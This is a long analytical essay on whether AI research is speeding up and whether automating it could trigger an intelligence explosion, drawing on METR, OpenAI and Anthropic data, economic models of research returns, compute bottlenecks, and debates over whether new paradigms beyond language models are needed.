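Anthropic's interests could bias the evidence in either direction. The company was preparing to go public, and investors might welcome faster progress. But its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down, and a high figure would bring closer scrutiny. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

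### Why public models show less acceleration

Outsiders who look only at released models see less evidence of a speedup. Anthropic fitted a line to the index scores of its best public models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and the line rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend. But Claude Opus 4.7, released afterwards, was only about one point above the line. Mowshowitz says these data could support the view that Mythos was a single jump and the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same.

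Three unreleased models in METR's data weaken that explanation. They finished training between July and October 2026, and their scores continued the faster trend. These models are the main reason METR's estimate was 1.9 rather than the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with Claude Haiku 5.5.

A delay between training and release can hide a recent acceleration. If the pace of progress had doubled a year ago and companies waited six months to release each model, outsiders would have seen only six months of faster progress, perhaps in one or two models. Anthropic's researchers also use the unreleased models, so tests of public models may understate how much help those researchers get.

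But only Anthropic and its invited reviewers can check the scores that matter most. Three new models are also a small sample for estimating a trend, and even if the pace has increased, it may not last. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more.

### OpenAI's record of real research tasks

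In September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The human direction matters, since OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), shows that agents working alone still fail most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its researchers give them. Their success rate on these tasks rose from 13 per cent in March to 35 per cent in October. On tasks of two to four hours, it doubled from 23 to 46 per cent.

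Success also depends on the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also reports success rates of 69 per cent on communication tasks and 43 per cent on research infrastructure. Agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments.

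Naam uses these data to argue that AI is far less capable in real research than on benchmarks. After adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks, he finds that agents at OpenAI succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes. A similar chart from Google gives about 9 minutes. Forecasts that convert benchmark scores into task lengths give figures 33 and 41 times as long. METR's benchmark times come from generally skilled programmers, who can take much longer than experts in the relevant field. This could explain up to a tenfold difference, which would still leave a gap of three or four times.

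He also finds that the 80 per cent figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's report that success rates on longer tasks doubled or nearly tripled between March and October. The following curve helps to reconcile them:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ).

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the length at which agents succeed half the time, and β measures how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. OpenAI's two success rates for each month determine *h* and β, if 2.8 and 5.7 hours are typical lengths for the two groups of tasks.

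| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Calculated length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Calculated length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The length of task that agents could complete with 50 per cent success doubled about every five months, while the length they could complete with 80 per cent success barely changed. The last row is shaky because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those used to draw it, but it is close to Naam's own figure for October. The agents improved most on long tasks. Something other than length, such as unclear instructions or an unsuitable kind of work, may still have caused failures on short ones.

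Which figure matters depends on how researchers use the agents. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, an agent succeeds 46 per cent of the time, and the person needs 20 minutes to check its work. If the person redoes every failed task, the average time is

20 + 0.54 × 180 = 117 minutes,

so the agent makes this work about 1.5 times as fast. At March's success rate of 23 per cent, the gain would have been only 1.1 times. An agent that fails more than half the time can therefore be a considerable help when its mistakes are easy to find. If checking took longer than about 83 minutes, it would slow the person down. For research that nobody checks, even 80 per cent reliability would be too low, because a chain of five such tasks would succeed only a third of the time.

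METR's estimate and Naam's can both be roughly right, because supervised help can speed up progress a great deal before agents can work alone for long. Mowshowitz notes that a doubling of the pace is several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known 2025 scenario in which AI research soon automates itself. Naam notes that the same scenario overestimates the length of the tasks agents can do in real research by more than a hundred times.

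OpenAI's researchers value the help. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which would come to about $600,000 over 250 working days. When OpenAI asked what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, the median answer was 40 per cent of their team's staff. By that answer, six people with agents are worth as much as ten without them, so the agents are worth about as much as two-thirds more staff. But this is a self-report, and two-thirds more staff would usually speed up research by less than two-thirds. As TechRadar points out, OpenAI's measures of research activity don't independently establish that science is progressing faster.

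### Tasks that require judgement

METR returned to the abilities of public models on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update extended METR's work on time horizons, a measure of how long a task a model can complete with a given probability. Human testers first do each task to establish how long it takes a person. In the original tests, the time horizon of the best models doubled about every four months. But those tasks became too easy for the models, and new tasks that might each take a person weeks are slow and expensive to calibrate.

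Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

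Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so that failure is more relevant than the one in philosophy. It resembles the failure of agents in two unpublished papers, where researchers rejected the agents' research results. How serious it is depends on how often people's evaluations would meet the same standard, because many human ideas are not useful either. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but said much more work was needed.

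Weak judgement matters more as the rest of the work gets faster. In the example where coding took half of a researcher's time, if coding becomes eight times as fast, the other work takes 89 per cent of the time. Doubling the speed of coding again would then raise output by only about 6 per cent. Unless models also get better at judgement, or cheap experiments can replace more of it, faster coding will speed up research less and less.

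## Would faster research turn into an intelligence explosion?

Faster research leads to an intelligence explosion only if each improvement in AI speeds up research by more than the next improvement gets harder to find. In a simple model from economics, this depends on a single number, *r*. Several estimates from the history of AI put *r* slightly above the level an explosion needs. But they give weaker support for an explosion when chips run short, and they can't rule out a limit to what the current framework can learn.

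### The condition for acceleration

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software. If *A* doubles, developers need half as much computing power to reach the same capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. It can be written as

d*A*/d*t* = *A*¹⁻ᵇ × *R*ᵏ,

where the left side is the speed at which software improves and *R* is research effort. The exponent *k* measures how much extra effort helps. If *k* = 1, twice the effort brings improvements twice as fast, but if researchers duplicate each other's work, *k* is lower. The exponent *b* measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

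(d*A*/d*t*)/*A* = *R*ᵏ/*A*ᵇ.

When *b* is above zero, a team of fixed size makes smaller and smaller percentage gains as *A* rises. This is normal; industries from agriculture to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep growing at the same rate.

The returns to research, *r*, equal *k*/*b*. When *k* = 1, *r* is the number of times *A* doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

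Now suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*ᵏ⁻ᵇ. It rises if *k* is greater than *b*, that is, if *r* is greater than 1. It stays constant if *r* is exactly 1 and falls if *r* is below 1.

For example, if *k* = 1 and *r* = 1.2, then *b* is 0.83. After a 16-fold gain in *A*, growth is 16⁰·¹⁷, or about 1.6, times as fast as at the start. The same calculation for other values gives:

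| *r* | Growth rate after a 16-fold gain in *A* (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.02 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1.0 | 1 |
| 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1.9 | 3.7 |
| 3.6 | 7.4 |

Published estimates cover this whole range.

### Estimating *r* from the past

If research effort grows at a steady rate for long enough, the model implies that software efficiency grows *r* times as fast. Researchers can therefore estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every 6 months, *r* is 1.2 when research effort doubles every 7.2 months and 0.7 when it doubles every 4.2 months.

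Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made this comparison in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They found that the time efficiency took to double ranged from 25 days for the video game Dota to 16 months for image recognition. They gave most weight to language models. One study found that the efficiency of training these models had doubled about every 8 months, and an informal analysis found that the cost of running them had halved about every 3.6 months. Eth and Davidson settled on about 6 months for both. They measured effort by the number of human researchers in the field and concluded that software was probably improving faster than the effort needed to improve it was growing. If so, *r* is above 1, and AI that fully automated AI research could produce far more advanced AI within months, even without new chips.

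More recent data suggest a similar or slightly slower rate of improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the computing power needed to match GPT-2's pretraining error fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency doubled about every nine months. But this figure leaves out later stages of training, where much recent progress has happened.

Other estimates of *r* also tend to be above 1, with wide margins of error. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites a range of 0.8 to 3.5 from Epoch AI, and a central estimate of 1.2 from Davidson and Tom Houlden, who thought anything from 0.4 to 3.6 was possible. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI.

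As the number of researchers grew, laboratories also gained far more computing power for experiments. If some of the improvement in software came from those extra experiments, dividing that improvement by the growth in researchers alone gives too high an *r*.

Automation would still matter if *r* were below 1. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes Patel's estimate that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work in a week as a person, because it would work about ten times as fast and around the clock. Suppose full automation multiplied research effort by 50 overnight, with *k* = 1 and *r* = 0.7. Progress would immediately become 50 times as fast and then slow down. If software efficiency had been doubling every six months, it would increase about 9,000-fold in the 20 months before growth fell back to its old rate. That is more than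 six years of ordinary progress in less than two, but it would not be an intelligence explosion, because progress would be slowing the whole time.

### Experiments on a fixed number of chips

The 9,000-fold figure is based on the assumption that research effort can rise 50-fold while the number of chips stays the same. But AI systems that do research need chips to test their ideas as well as to run.

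What happens then depends on whether researchers and experiments are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, a laboratory with plenty of researchers can manage with fewer experiments, perhaps by planning each one more carefully. If they are complements, it needs both, and extra researchers soon have nothing to do, like extra bakers in a bakery with one oven. Economists often describe both cases with the formula

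*R*ˢ = ½*L*ˢ + ½*E*ˢ,

where *L* is research labour, *E* is computing power for experiments, and *s* determines how easily one replaces the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *s*). It is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. If AI multiplies research labour by 1,000 while computing power for experiments stays fixed, effort rises as follows:

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort |
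|---|---|
| 2 (substitutes) | 266 times |
| 1 (in between) | 32 times |
| 0.5 (complements) | 2 times |

In the last case, effort could at most double, no matter how many researchers the laboratory ran. A software-only explosion would then be impossible even if *r* had looked high beforehand, because *R* could no longer keep up with *A*.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied which case applies to AI in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025) and got opposite answers depending on whether they assumed that experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. The price of a given amount of computation has fallen, so if laboratories spend a rising share of their budgets on computing power, they seem to be replacing researchers with something cheaper. But if a useful experiment has to be a fixed fraction of the size of a frontier training run, its price has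 risen, because frontier runs have grown so much. Laboratories that spend more on experiments as the price rises probably can't do without them. The same spending can therefore suggest that computing power and researchers are substitutes or that they are complements. Chan and colleagues say that the limited data are evidence against a software-driven explosion if experiments do have to grow in proportion.

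Nobody knows how large experiments need to be. Small ones can mislead, but researchers can already use scaling laws to predict some results from very small runs, and AI researchers might find better ways to do this. Forethought also argues that better algorithms reduce the computing power experiments need. That helps if researchers can keep testing ideas on models of a fixed capability. It helps much less if each new experiment has to test a more capable model and so still takes, say, 1 per cent of a company's chips for a month. The company can then run only 100 experiments a month, however efficient its software becomes.

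In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam reports OpenAI data consistent with a shortage of experiments. Token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while each researcher ran only 60 per cent more experiments. If this relationship held, doubling the tokens would raise the number of experiments by about 7 per cent. The comparison is imperfect, because better planning could make each experiment more useful and many of the tokens may have gone to other work.

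The bottleneck could matter even if researchers and experiments are not strict complements. Greenblatt's formula gives researchers' speed an exponent of 0.55, so if computing power is fixed, an *r* of 1.2 for both inputs together falls to 0.66, and an *r* of 1.9 falls to just over 1. This objection applies less directly to Davidson and Houlden's estimate of 1.2, because it is meant to measure the return to cognitive work alone.

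Training also takes time. A frontier training run can last three months or more, so laboratories could not produce a new model every week simply by adding researchers. They could keep improving the same model after pretraining, or use efficiency gains to shorten the runs. But Ord shows that growth can become infinite at a definite date only if the time each trip around the loop takes rapidly approaches zero. The simple equation predicts infinite growth at a definite date whenever *r* stays above 1 because it leaves out this delay. An explosion in the weaker sense, in which progress keeps accelerating, doesn't require the loop time to approach zero.

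### Three types of explosion

If a shortage of chips stops a software explosion, AI might still accelerate its own progress by helping to make more chips. Forethought distinguishes three types of explosion according to how much of the work AI takes over. Its estimates, which it calls very rough, are:

| Type | What AI automates | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible gain in effective computing power |
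|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Months, to train new models | 50% | 10¹² times |
| AI technology | AI research and chip design | Many months, to produce the new chips | 75% | 10¹⁸ times |
| Full stack | All of the above, plus making chips and building factories | Years, to build factories | 90% | 10²³ times |

These chances apply once AI has automated the work, and they leave out regulation and conflict. Effective computing power combines the number and quality of chips with the efficiency of the software they run. The last column gives the total gain before progress reaches physical limits if it uses only energy captured on Earth.

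The chances rise down the table because the returns to research are higher in hardware. Each time research inputs in hardware have doubled, computing power per dollar has doubled about five times, though the return to cognitive work alone would be lower. In the full-stack case, the argument depends very little on new ideas. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, and if the robots also improve their own design, output more than doubles.

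A full-stack explosion would take longer to begin and would require AI that can handle the physical world, so LeCun's objection matters more here than it does for software. Language models that can do AI research but cannot predict what happens when a robot grips a wafer might start a software explosion, but they could not run a chip industry by themselves. If the software loop is too weak to cause an explosion on its own, the models or human researchers would have to find a better framework for robotics.

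### How strong is the loop now?

Most estimates of *r* are for a future in which AI does all the research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (updated September 2026), the economist Tom Cunningham and eight colleagues also tried to measure the loop as it is today, with people still doing much of the work. They divide the effect of better software into two parts. Better software directly makes the next improvement easier or harder to find, and it also makes models more capable, which helps researchers make further improvements. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1 per cent gain in software efficiency raises the speed of improvement by more than 1 per cent through the two effects combined. If the direct effect were 0.2 per cent, for instance, the effect through better models would have to exceed 0.8 per cent.

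Cunningham and his colleagues estimate that this condition holds if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Since companies launched coding agents, the actual figure has been around 9 per cent. Because these gains compound, a ten-point rise in the index would make research about 2.4 times as productive at 9 per cent a point, and 4 times as productive at 15 per cent.

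They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating in a self-sustaining way, but that the return has been rising and could pass the threshold soon. The 9 per cent comes from reported gains among engineers, and such reports tend to be too high. Two of them wrote in a research note published by METR (2026) that the calibration is "very loose", and that its most uncertain part is the effect of better models on algorithmic progress. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

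The paper also considers whether AI might get better at some kinds of algorithmic improvement but not others. Models might keep finding faster code while people still have to supply new training methods, and the slower work would then limit the whole loop. Interconnects makes a broader argument of this sort, predicting that models will become central to AI development but that adding more agents and computing power will bring more repetition and waste. On that view, *r* would decline gradually as the systems became more complex.

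Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop is much further from the threshold. He tentatively estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger even to sustain itself, whereas the figures of 9 and 15 per cent imply a factor of only about 1.7. Part of the difference probably comes from how each side measures AI's help. Cunningham and his colleagues start from how much more productive engineers say they are, while Naam gives more weight to the fact that output has risen much less than the use of AI. He expects that AI will eventually do research autonomously but doubts that this would lead to runaway superintelligence without a major conceptual breakthrough.

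In his second article, Naam challenges the assumption that very large numbers of agents can do proportionally more research. Eth and Davidson assume that twice as many researchers produce twice as much (*k* = 1). Naam reports that Chan and colleagues assume software improves about 2.6 times as fast when effective research labour doubles (*k* ≈ 1.4). But in the experiments he reviews, adding agents to a hard problem brings logarithmic gains at best. If output rises with the logarithm of the number of agents, going from a thousand agents to a million only doubles it. With *k* = 1 it would rise 1,000-fold, and with *k* = 1.4 about 16,000-fold.

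If the returns are logarithmic, the loop will eventually fade as long as ideas keep getting harder to find at a steady percentage rate. But Naam's evidence concerns copies of the same model, and the loop also depends on each generation being smarter than the last. Ten thousand agents produced OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, but Naam points out that we can't tell from the number of agents how much the extra ones contributed. He is right that data from laboratories with thousands of human researchers may be a poor guide to laboratories with millions of AI researchers.

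Garicano and Imas took a similar view in November. According to Noahpinion, they found that AI progress had accelerated but each unit of progress had become more expensive. They used an economic model of recursive self-improvement to conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely. That doesn't rule one out, because ideas get harder to find whenever *b* is above zero, while a software explosion only requires *b* to be smaller than *k*. If *k* = 1 and *b* = 0.83, for example, ideas get considerably harder to find, but fully automated research still accelerates.

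Their finding about costs is more relevant to the faster pace that METR found at Anthropic. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports the objection that the company's spending on computing power has grown even faster than its models' capabilities. If spending can't keep growing at that rate, some of the acceleration will disappear.

### The case that an explosion is possible

Chan and colleagues are the most prominent group to argue that the loop could become strong enough. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped found deep learning, co-wrote the group's September paper, as did Sutton's collaborator Andrew Barto. So did Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose companies are trying to automate AI research. Pachocki and Clark therefore know the work well but also have an interest in how people see it.

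The paper estimates that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, a single leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ now. At the current pace of efficiency gains, this automated workforce could then grow 100-fold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

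If *r* stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else got in the way, Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years. The timing depends heavily on *r* and *k*. If *k* = 1 and software efficiency initially doubles every six months, the simple equation gives 1.4 years to reach a tenfold pace with an *r* of 1.9, but 3.9 years with an *r* of 1.2. With *k* at 1.4, those times fall to about 1.0 and 2.8 years. So if Naam is right that the higher *k* is unjustified, an explosion would be slower even with the same *r*.

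Chan and colleagues acknowledge that diminishing returns, shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow training runs could all hold back progress. They find the evidence on computing power mixed and have no direct evidence on how much slow training runs would matter. They consider an explosion possible but not certain, and they accept, citing Cunningham and colleagues, that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold needed for one.

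The two papers are compatible because Cunningham and his colleagues estimate the strength of today's partly automated loop, while Chan and colleagues ask what would happen if AI could do everything. A model that helps with half of research may have little effect on *r*'s threshold because people still limit the other half, but the loop could strengthen quickly as AI takes over the last human tasks. Forecasts of when that will happen vary. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat less than 50 per cent, below the forecast of the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*.

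### A ceiling that past data cannot reveal

The dispute over frameworks is about whether *r* will stay the same. Suppose *k* = 1 and *r* is 1.2 until software is 1,000 times as efficient as it is now. Progress would then be a little over three times as fast as it is now. Suppose few gains are left within the current framework at that point, and *r* drops to 0.2. The exponent *k* − *b* becomes −4, so after one more doubling of *A*, progress falls to a sixteenth of its peak speed. An economist with perfect data from before the drop would have estimated *r* at 1.2 and predicted an explosion.

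*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that models' capabilities could instead hit a hard limit while their efficiency kept accelerating. Companies would then get models that were ever cheaper to run but no better at choosing experiments. They could run many more copies, and Naam's evidence of poor returns to extra agents would matter most in that case.

Some estimates of how far software can improve already assume that there is no such ceiling. Forethought estimates a possible gain of about 10¹², partly by comparing AI with the human brain. It supposes that the first AI to match top human experts might need about 10²⁹ operations to train, while a person learns with about 10²⁴. Closing that gap would make training 100,000 times as efficient, which accounts for five of the twelve factors of ten. The other seven are a guess about how far software could go beyond the brain. But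 Sutskever says current models cannot learn as efficiently as a person. If the current framework can never produce models that do, most of the room for a software explosion lies outside it.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that AI will probably need new paradigms to learn efficiently from limited data. A shortage of data matters less in AI research, where models can run tests and learn from the results. It would matter more in fields such as biology, where experiments are slow and expensive. Language models could therefore rapidly accelerate AI research and still reach a limit in other fields.

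History is also an uncertain guide because it includes changes that people made to the framework itself. The language-model data that Eth and Davidson used go back to 2012, five years before the transformer, and they, like Chan and colleagues, count new paradigms as software improvements. If AI systems could refine transformers but not invent their successor, *r* could be lower once they do all the research than it was when people did it. Forethought uses computer algorithms in general as a guide to what might follow a shift to a very different kind of system. About a quarter of the algorithm families studied doubled in efficiency in less than a year on average, but close to half hardly improved at all. A new framework could therefore begin with either a high or a low *r*.

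None of this is evidence that a ceiling exists. A sceptic can always claim that one lies just beyond the latest data, and language models have already passed several limits that critics thought were fundamental. Anyone who expects *r* to fall needs a reason, such as a lasting failure to learn from few examples. But expecting it to stay above 1 also requires a reason to think that a trend from one period of AI research will continue when AI does the research and the easiest improvements are gone.

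## If a new framework is needed, do language models bring it nearer?

If the sceptics are right that the current framework has a ceiling below general intelligence, an intelligence explosion requires a new framework. Language models could speed up or delay its discovery. They help with research, and the money spent on them has bought chips that a new framework could use, but they also draw people and money away from the search for one. They probably help more than they hinder, but the evidence is thin because most of it concerns improving language models rather than finding a replacement.

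### How long might the wait be?

Some people conclude that if AGI needs a new framework, it must be far away. The writer Scott Alexander disputes this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026). He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has already lasted, the longer it will probably continue. If an advance of a given size last came *a* years ago, the chance of waiting more than another *x* years for the next one is

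*a*/(*a* + *x*).

If today is a random moment between two advances, and the last one came *a* years ago, there is a 50 per cent chance that at least half of the interval has passed, which would put the next advance at most *a* years away. There is a 25 per cent chance that at least three-quarters of it has passed, which would put the next advance at most *a*/3 years away.

The transformer appeared nine years before Alexander wrote, so he gives another advance of that size a 50 per cent chance of arriving within nine years and a 25 per cent chance within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he gives a 50 per cent chance within 16 years and a 25 per cent chance within about five. People who think language models will suffice expect AGI in roughly the same three to five years, so he sees no reason for sceptics to relax.

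But sceptics can choose a different starting date. LeCun accepts deep learning and rejects language models, so the transformer's date suits his view. Someone who shares Sutskever's concern about data efficiency might instead blame the way networks learn, through a huge number of small adjustments to their weights. That method became well known in 1986 with backpropagation, an algorithm that works out how much each weight in a many-layered network contributed to the error. Alexander's list of landmarks leaves it out, and starting from it makes the wait much longer:

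| Last comparable advance | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 90% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 3 years | 9 years | 81 years |
| Deep learning (2010) | 5 years | 16 years | 144 years |
| Backpropagation (1986) | 13 years | 40 years | 360 years |

Alexander is right that needing a breakthrough does not mean AGI is distant, but his formula does not rule out a long wait. As the last column shows, it gives a 10 per cent chance that even a transformer-sized advance takes more than 81 years.

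The formula also depends on being applied at a random moment. In 1968, a year after Alexander's date for the multi-layer perceptron (an early neural network), it would have given a 50 per cent chance of another landmark within a year and only a 2 per cent chance of waiting at least until 2010, the next date on his list. The formula is unreliable just after an advance, and 2026 may be an unusual time too. Alexander expects a shorter wait than the formula implies, because the number of AI researchers has grown at an unprecedented rate and AI itself will do more of the work.

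An advance as large as the transformer might not supply what AGI lacks. If only half of such advances did, the chance of getting a suitable one within three years would be roughly one in eight.

It can also take years to make a new framework work. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but Alexander says developers spent most of that time scaling up and already have the chips to scale up the next method. He expects that if language models stop improving, laboratories will spend a few months trying proposals they already have, and progress will then resume where it left off. This is the weakest step in his argument. It assumes that one of those proposals works and soon matches language models that companies have spent years refining, but neural networks themselves trailed rival methods for decades.

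### The case that language models delay the successor

In June 2024, Chollet told Patel in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by "probably like 5-10 years". He blamed the company for ending the open publication of frontier research and for setting off enthusiasm in which language models "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He called them an off-ramp on the path to AGI. Two months earlier, LeCun had described a language model as "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end", according to The Next Web (2024).

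The loss of openness is easy to confirm. Mike Knoop, who launched the ARC Prize with Chollet, noted in the same interview that the papers on GPT-4 and Gemini left out the technical details, whereas the transformer came out of a period of open sharing. Chollet added that large laboratories had tried his ARC puzzles, done badly, and not published the results. Other researchers may waste time repeating the same failures.

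However, Chollet's two complaints are hard to reconcile. If language models lead away from AGI, keeping their methods secret should not slow down researchers pursuing other approaches. Secrecy delays the successor only if the closed laboratories are learning things that would help build it, and in that case language model research is not entirely a diversion.

His claim about lost effort is harder to test. He said that about a thousandth as many people worked on AI in 2015 or 2016, yet progress was faster because they explored more directions. Taken literally, that figure weakens his case. If one AI researcher in a hundred now works on something other than language models, that is still ten times as many people as the whole field had then. Chollet could answer that progress depends on the variety of their ideas, but he gave no measure of it. Counts of papers and researchers by topic, before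 and after ChatGPT, would be much better evidence than his recollection.

Funding is just as hard to interpret. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion, Brown University (2026) reports. That is about one three-hundredth of what the largest technology firms planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2025. This gap doesn't show that the alternatives are underfunded, because much of the infrastructure serves paying customers, and a method still in the laboratory needs less of it. Whether language models have reduced LeCun's funding depends on how much investors would have given him if ChatGPT had not made them excited about AI.

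Competition for attention may hurt the search for a new framework more than competition for money. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who expects AGI to resemble the brain, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that a new method will struggle to attract interest until it does something language models can't. That gets harder as language models improve. Alexander likewise thinks leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new frameworks while scaling still works. If so, and if language models don't reach their limit until 2035, much of the serious search could be delayed until then, although the people searching would have far better tools.

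### Have Chollet and LeCun changed their minds?

Chollet told Patel in 2024 that he would change his mind about language models if he saw many cases in which a model adapted on the fly to a task that was truly new to it. Patel said his more optimistic friends expected developers to add deliberate reasoning through reinforcement learning within a couple of years and thought this would be fairly straightforward. Chollet thought it was the hard part, though he called this "an empirical question."

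Six months later, OpenAI's o3 made its jump on Chollet's first set of puzzles. ARC Prize announced that it showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison, 2024). Chollet did not conclude that scaling was enough. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that in 2025 he compared skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones, and that o3 was still doing badly on his second set. In September 2026 he helped review an ARC Prize post that called GPT-6 Astra "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities" but said it was not AGI.

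So he has partly changed his view of what these models can do. Neither ARC Prize statement mentions his estimate of a five-to-ten-year delay, but the results make it harder to defend. By his own test, the effort spent on language models produced some of the adaptability he said was missing. The same effort might still have produced more if it had been spent on other methods.

LeCun has not changed his view. In a January 2026 interview with the New York Times, quoted in New Savanna (2026), he said that the industry had become "L.L.M.-pilled". In a lecture at Brown that April, he said it was "complete BS" to count on language models reaching human-level intelligence. He has also tried to steer others away from working on language models. The Decoder's *Meta's LeCun says students interested in next-gen AI shouldn't bother with LLMs* reports his advice to students, and Language Log's *AMI not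 AGI?* describes him giving researchers the same advice in a talk in Paris.

### What the alternatives offer

AMI Labs is building on JEPA, LeCun's design for predicting abstract states. He wants the company's systems to learn from images, video, audio and scientific data, and to be safe by design instead of through later fine-tuning. Results so far, such as those from Meta's robots, are modest. Transformer reports that AMI Labs hopes to extend the approach beyond the physical world, to goals such as entering a new market.

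Other companies are pursuing world models too. At the start of 2025, Google DeepMind announced plans for very large generative models that simulate the world. LeCun rejects this generative approach. World models already make photorealistic images and help train self-driving cars. According to Transformer, most of the other start-ups looking beyond language models work on either world models or reinforcement learning, and at least one won't disclose what it is working on.

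Chollet's preferred alternative is program synthesis, which searches combinations of simple operations for a program that fits the examples. One or two examples may be enough, far fewer than a deep network needs. But the search can become very large, since choosing from 100 operations at each of ten steps gives 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible programs. Chollet therefore wants to use a neural network to pick out the most promising next steps. If it could narrow each choice to three, the search would cover only 3¹⁰ programs, or about 59,000.

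A language model that writes code could supply those suggestions, and AlphaEvolve already uses one in a similar way. So although Chollet complained that language models were a distraction, his framework might need one as part of a larger search.

There are also several replacements for the transformer, including Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM, and some process long texts with much less computation. But a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* observes that these designs match the transformer without doing much better, and infers that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another reader replies that the shared bottleneck might be the overall approach. Both explanations fit the evidence, since all of these networks learn by adjusting weights on much the same data.

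### How large a change is needed?

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, distinguish evolutions of the current paradigm from paradigm shifts. They see fairly broad agreement that today's methods will not reach human-level AGI as they stand. But they count the most popular remedies as evolutions, because many researchers are already working on them with the largest models. These remedies include continual learning, much longer memory and better decision-making by agents. A shift would be something like a completely new architecture or a new way of optimising it. They call the effects of true shifts "near impossible" to predict.

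The diversion argument has force only if AGI needs a shift, particularly one that owes little to transformers. If AGI needs only evolutions, money spent on language models pays directly for the missing research. DeepMind has an interest in evolutions being enough, since its parent company sells language models, but the sceptics with rival companies have an interest in a shift being necessary.

*From AGI to ASI* lists the possible failure of neural networks as one of the main obstacles to progress, and suggests as a partial answer that AI below the level of AGI could help find a replacement. The sceptical argument leaves out this possibility, and how plausible it is depends on what sort of help the search needs. Genewein and colleagues also describe an "abstraction barrier": language models learn mostly from concepts that people have already formed, so they may be unable to form new ones from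 raw data. If they can't, people would have to supply the new concept, and the models could only help test it.

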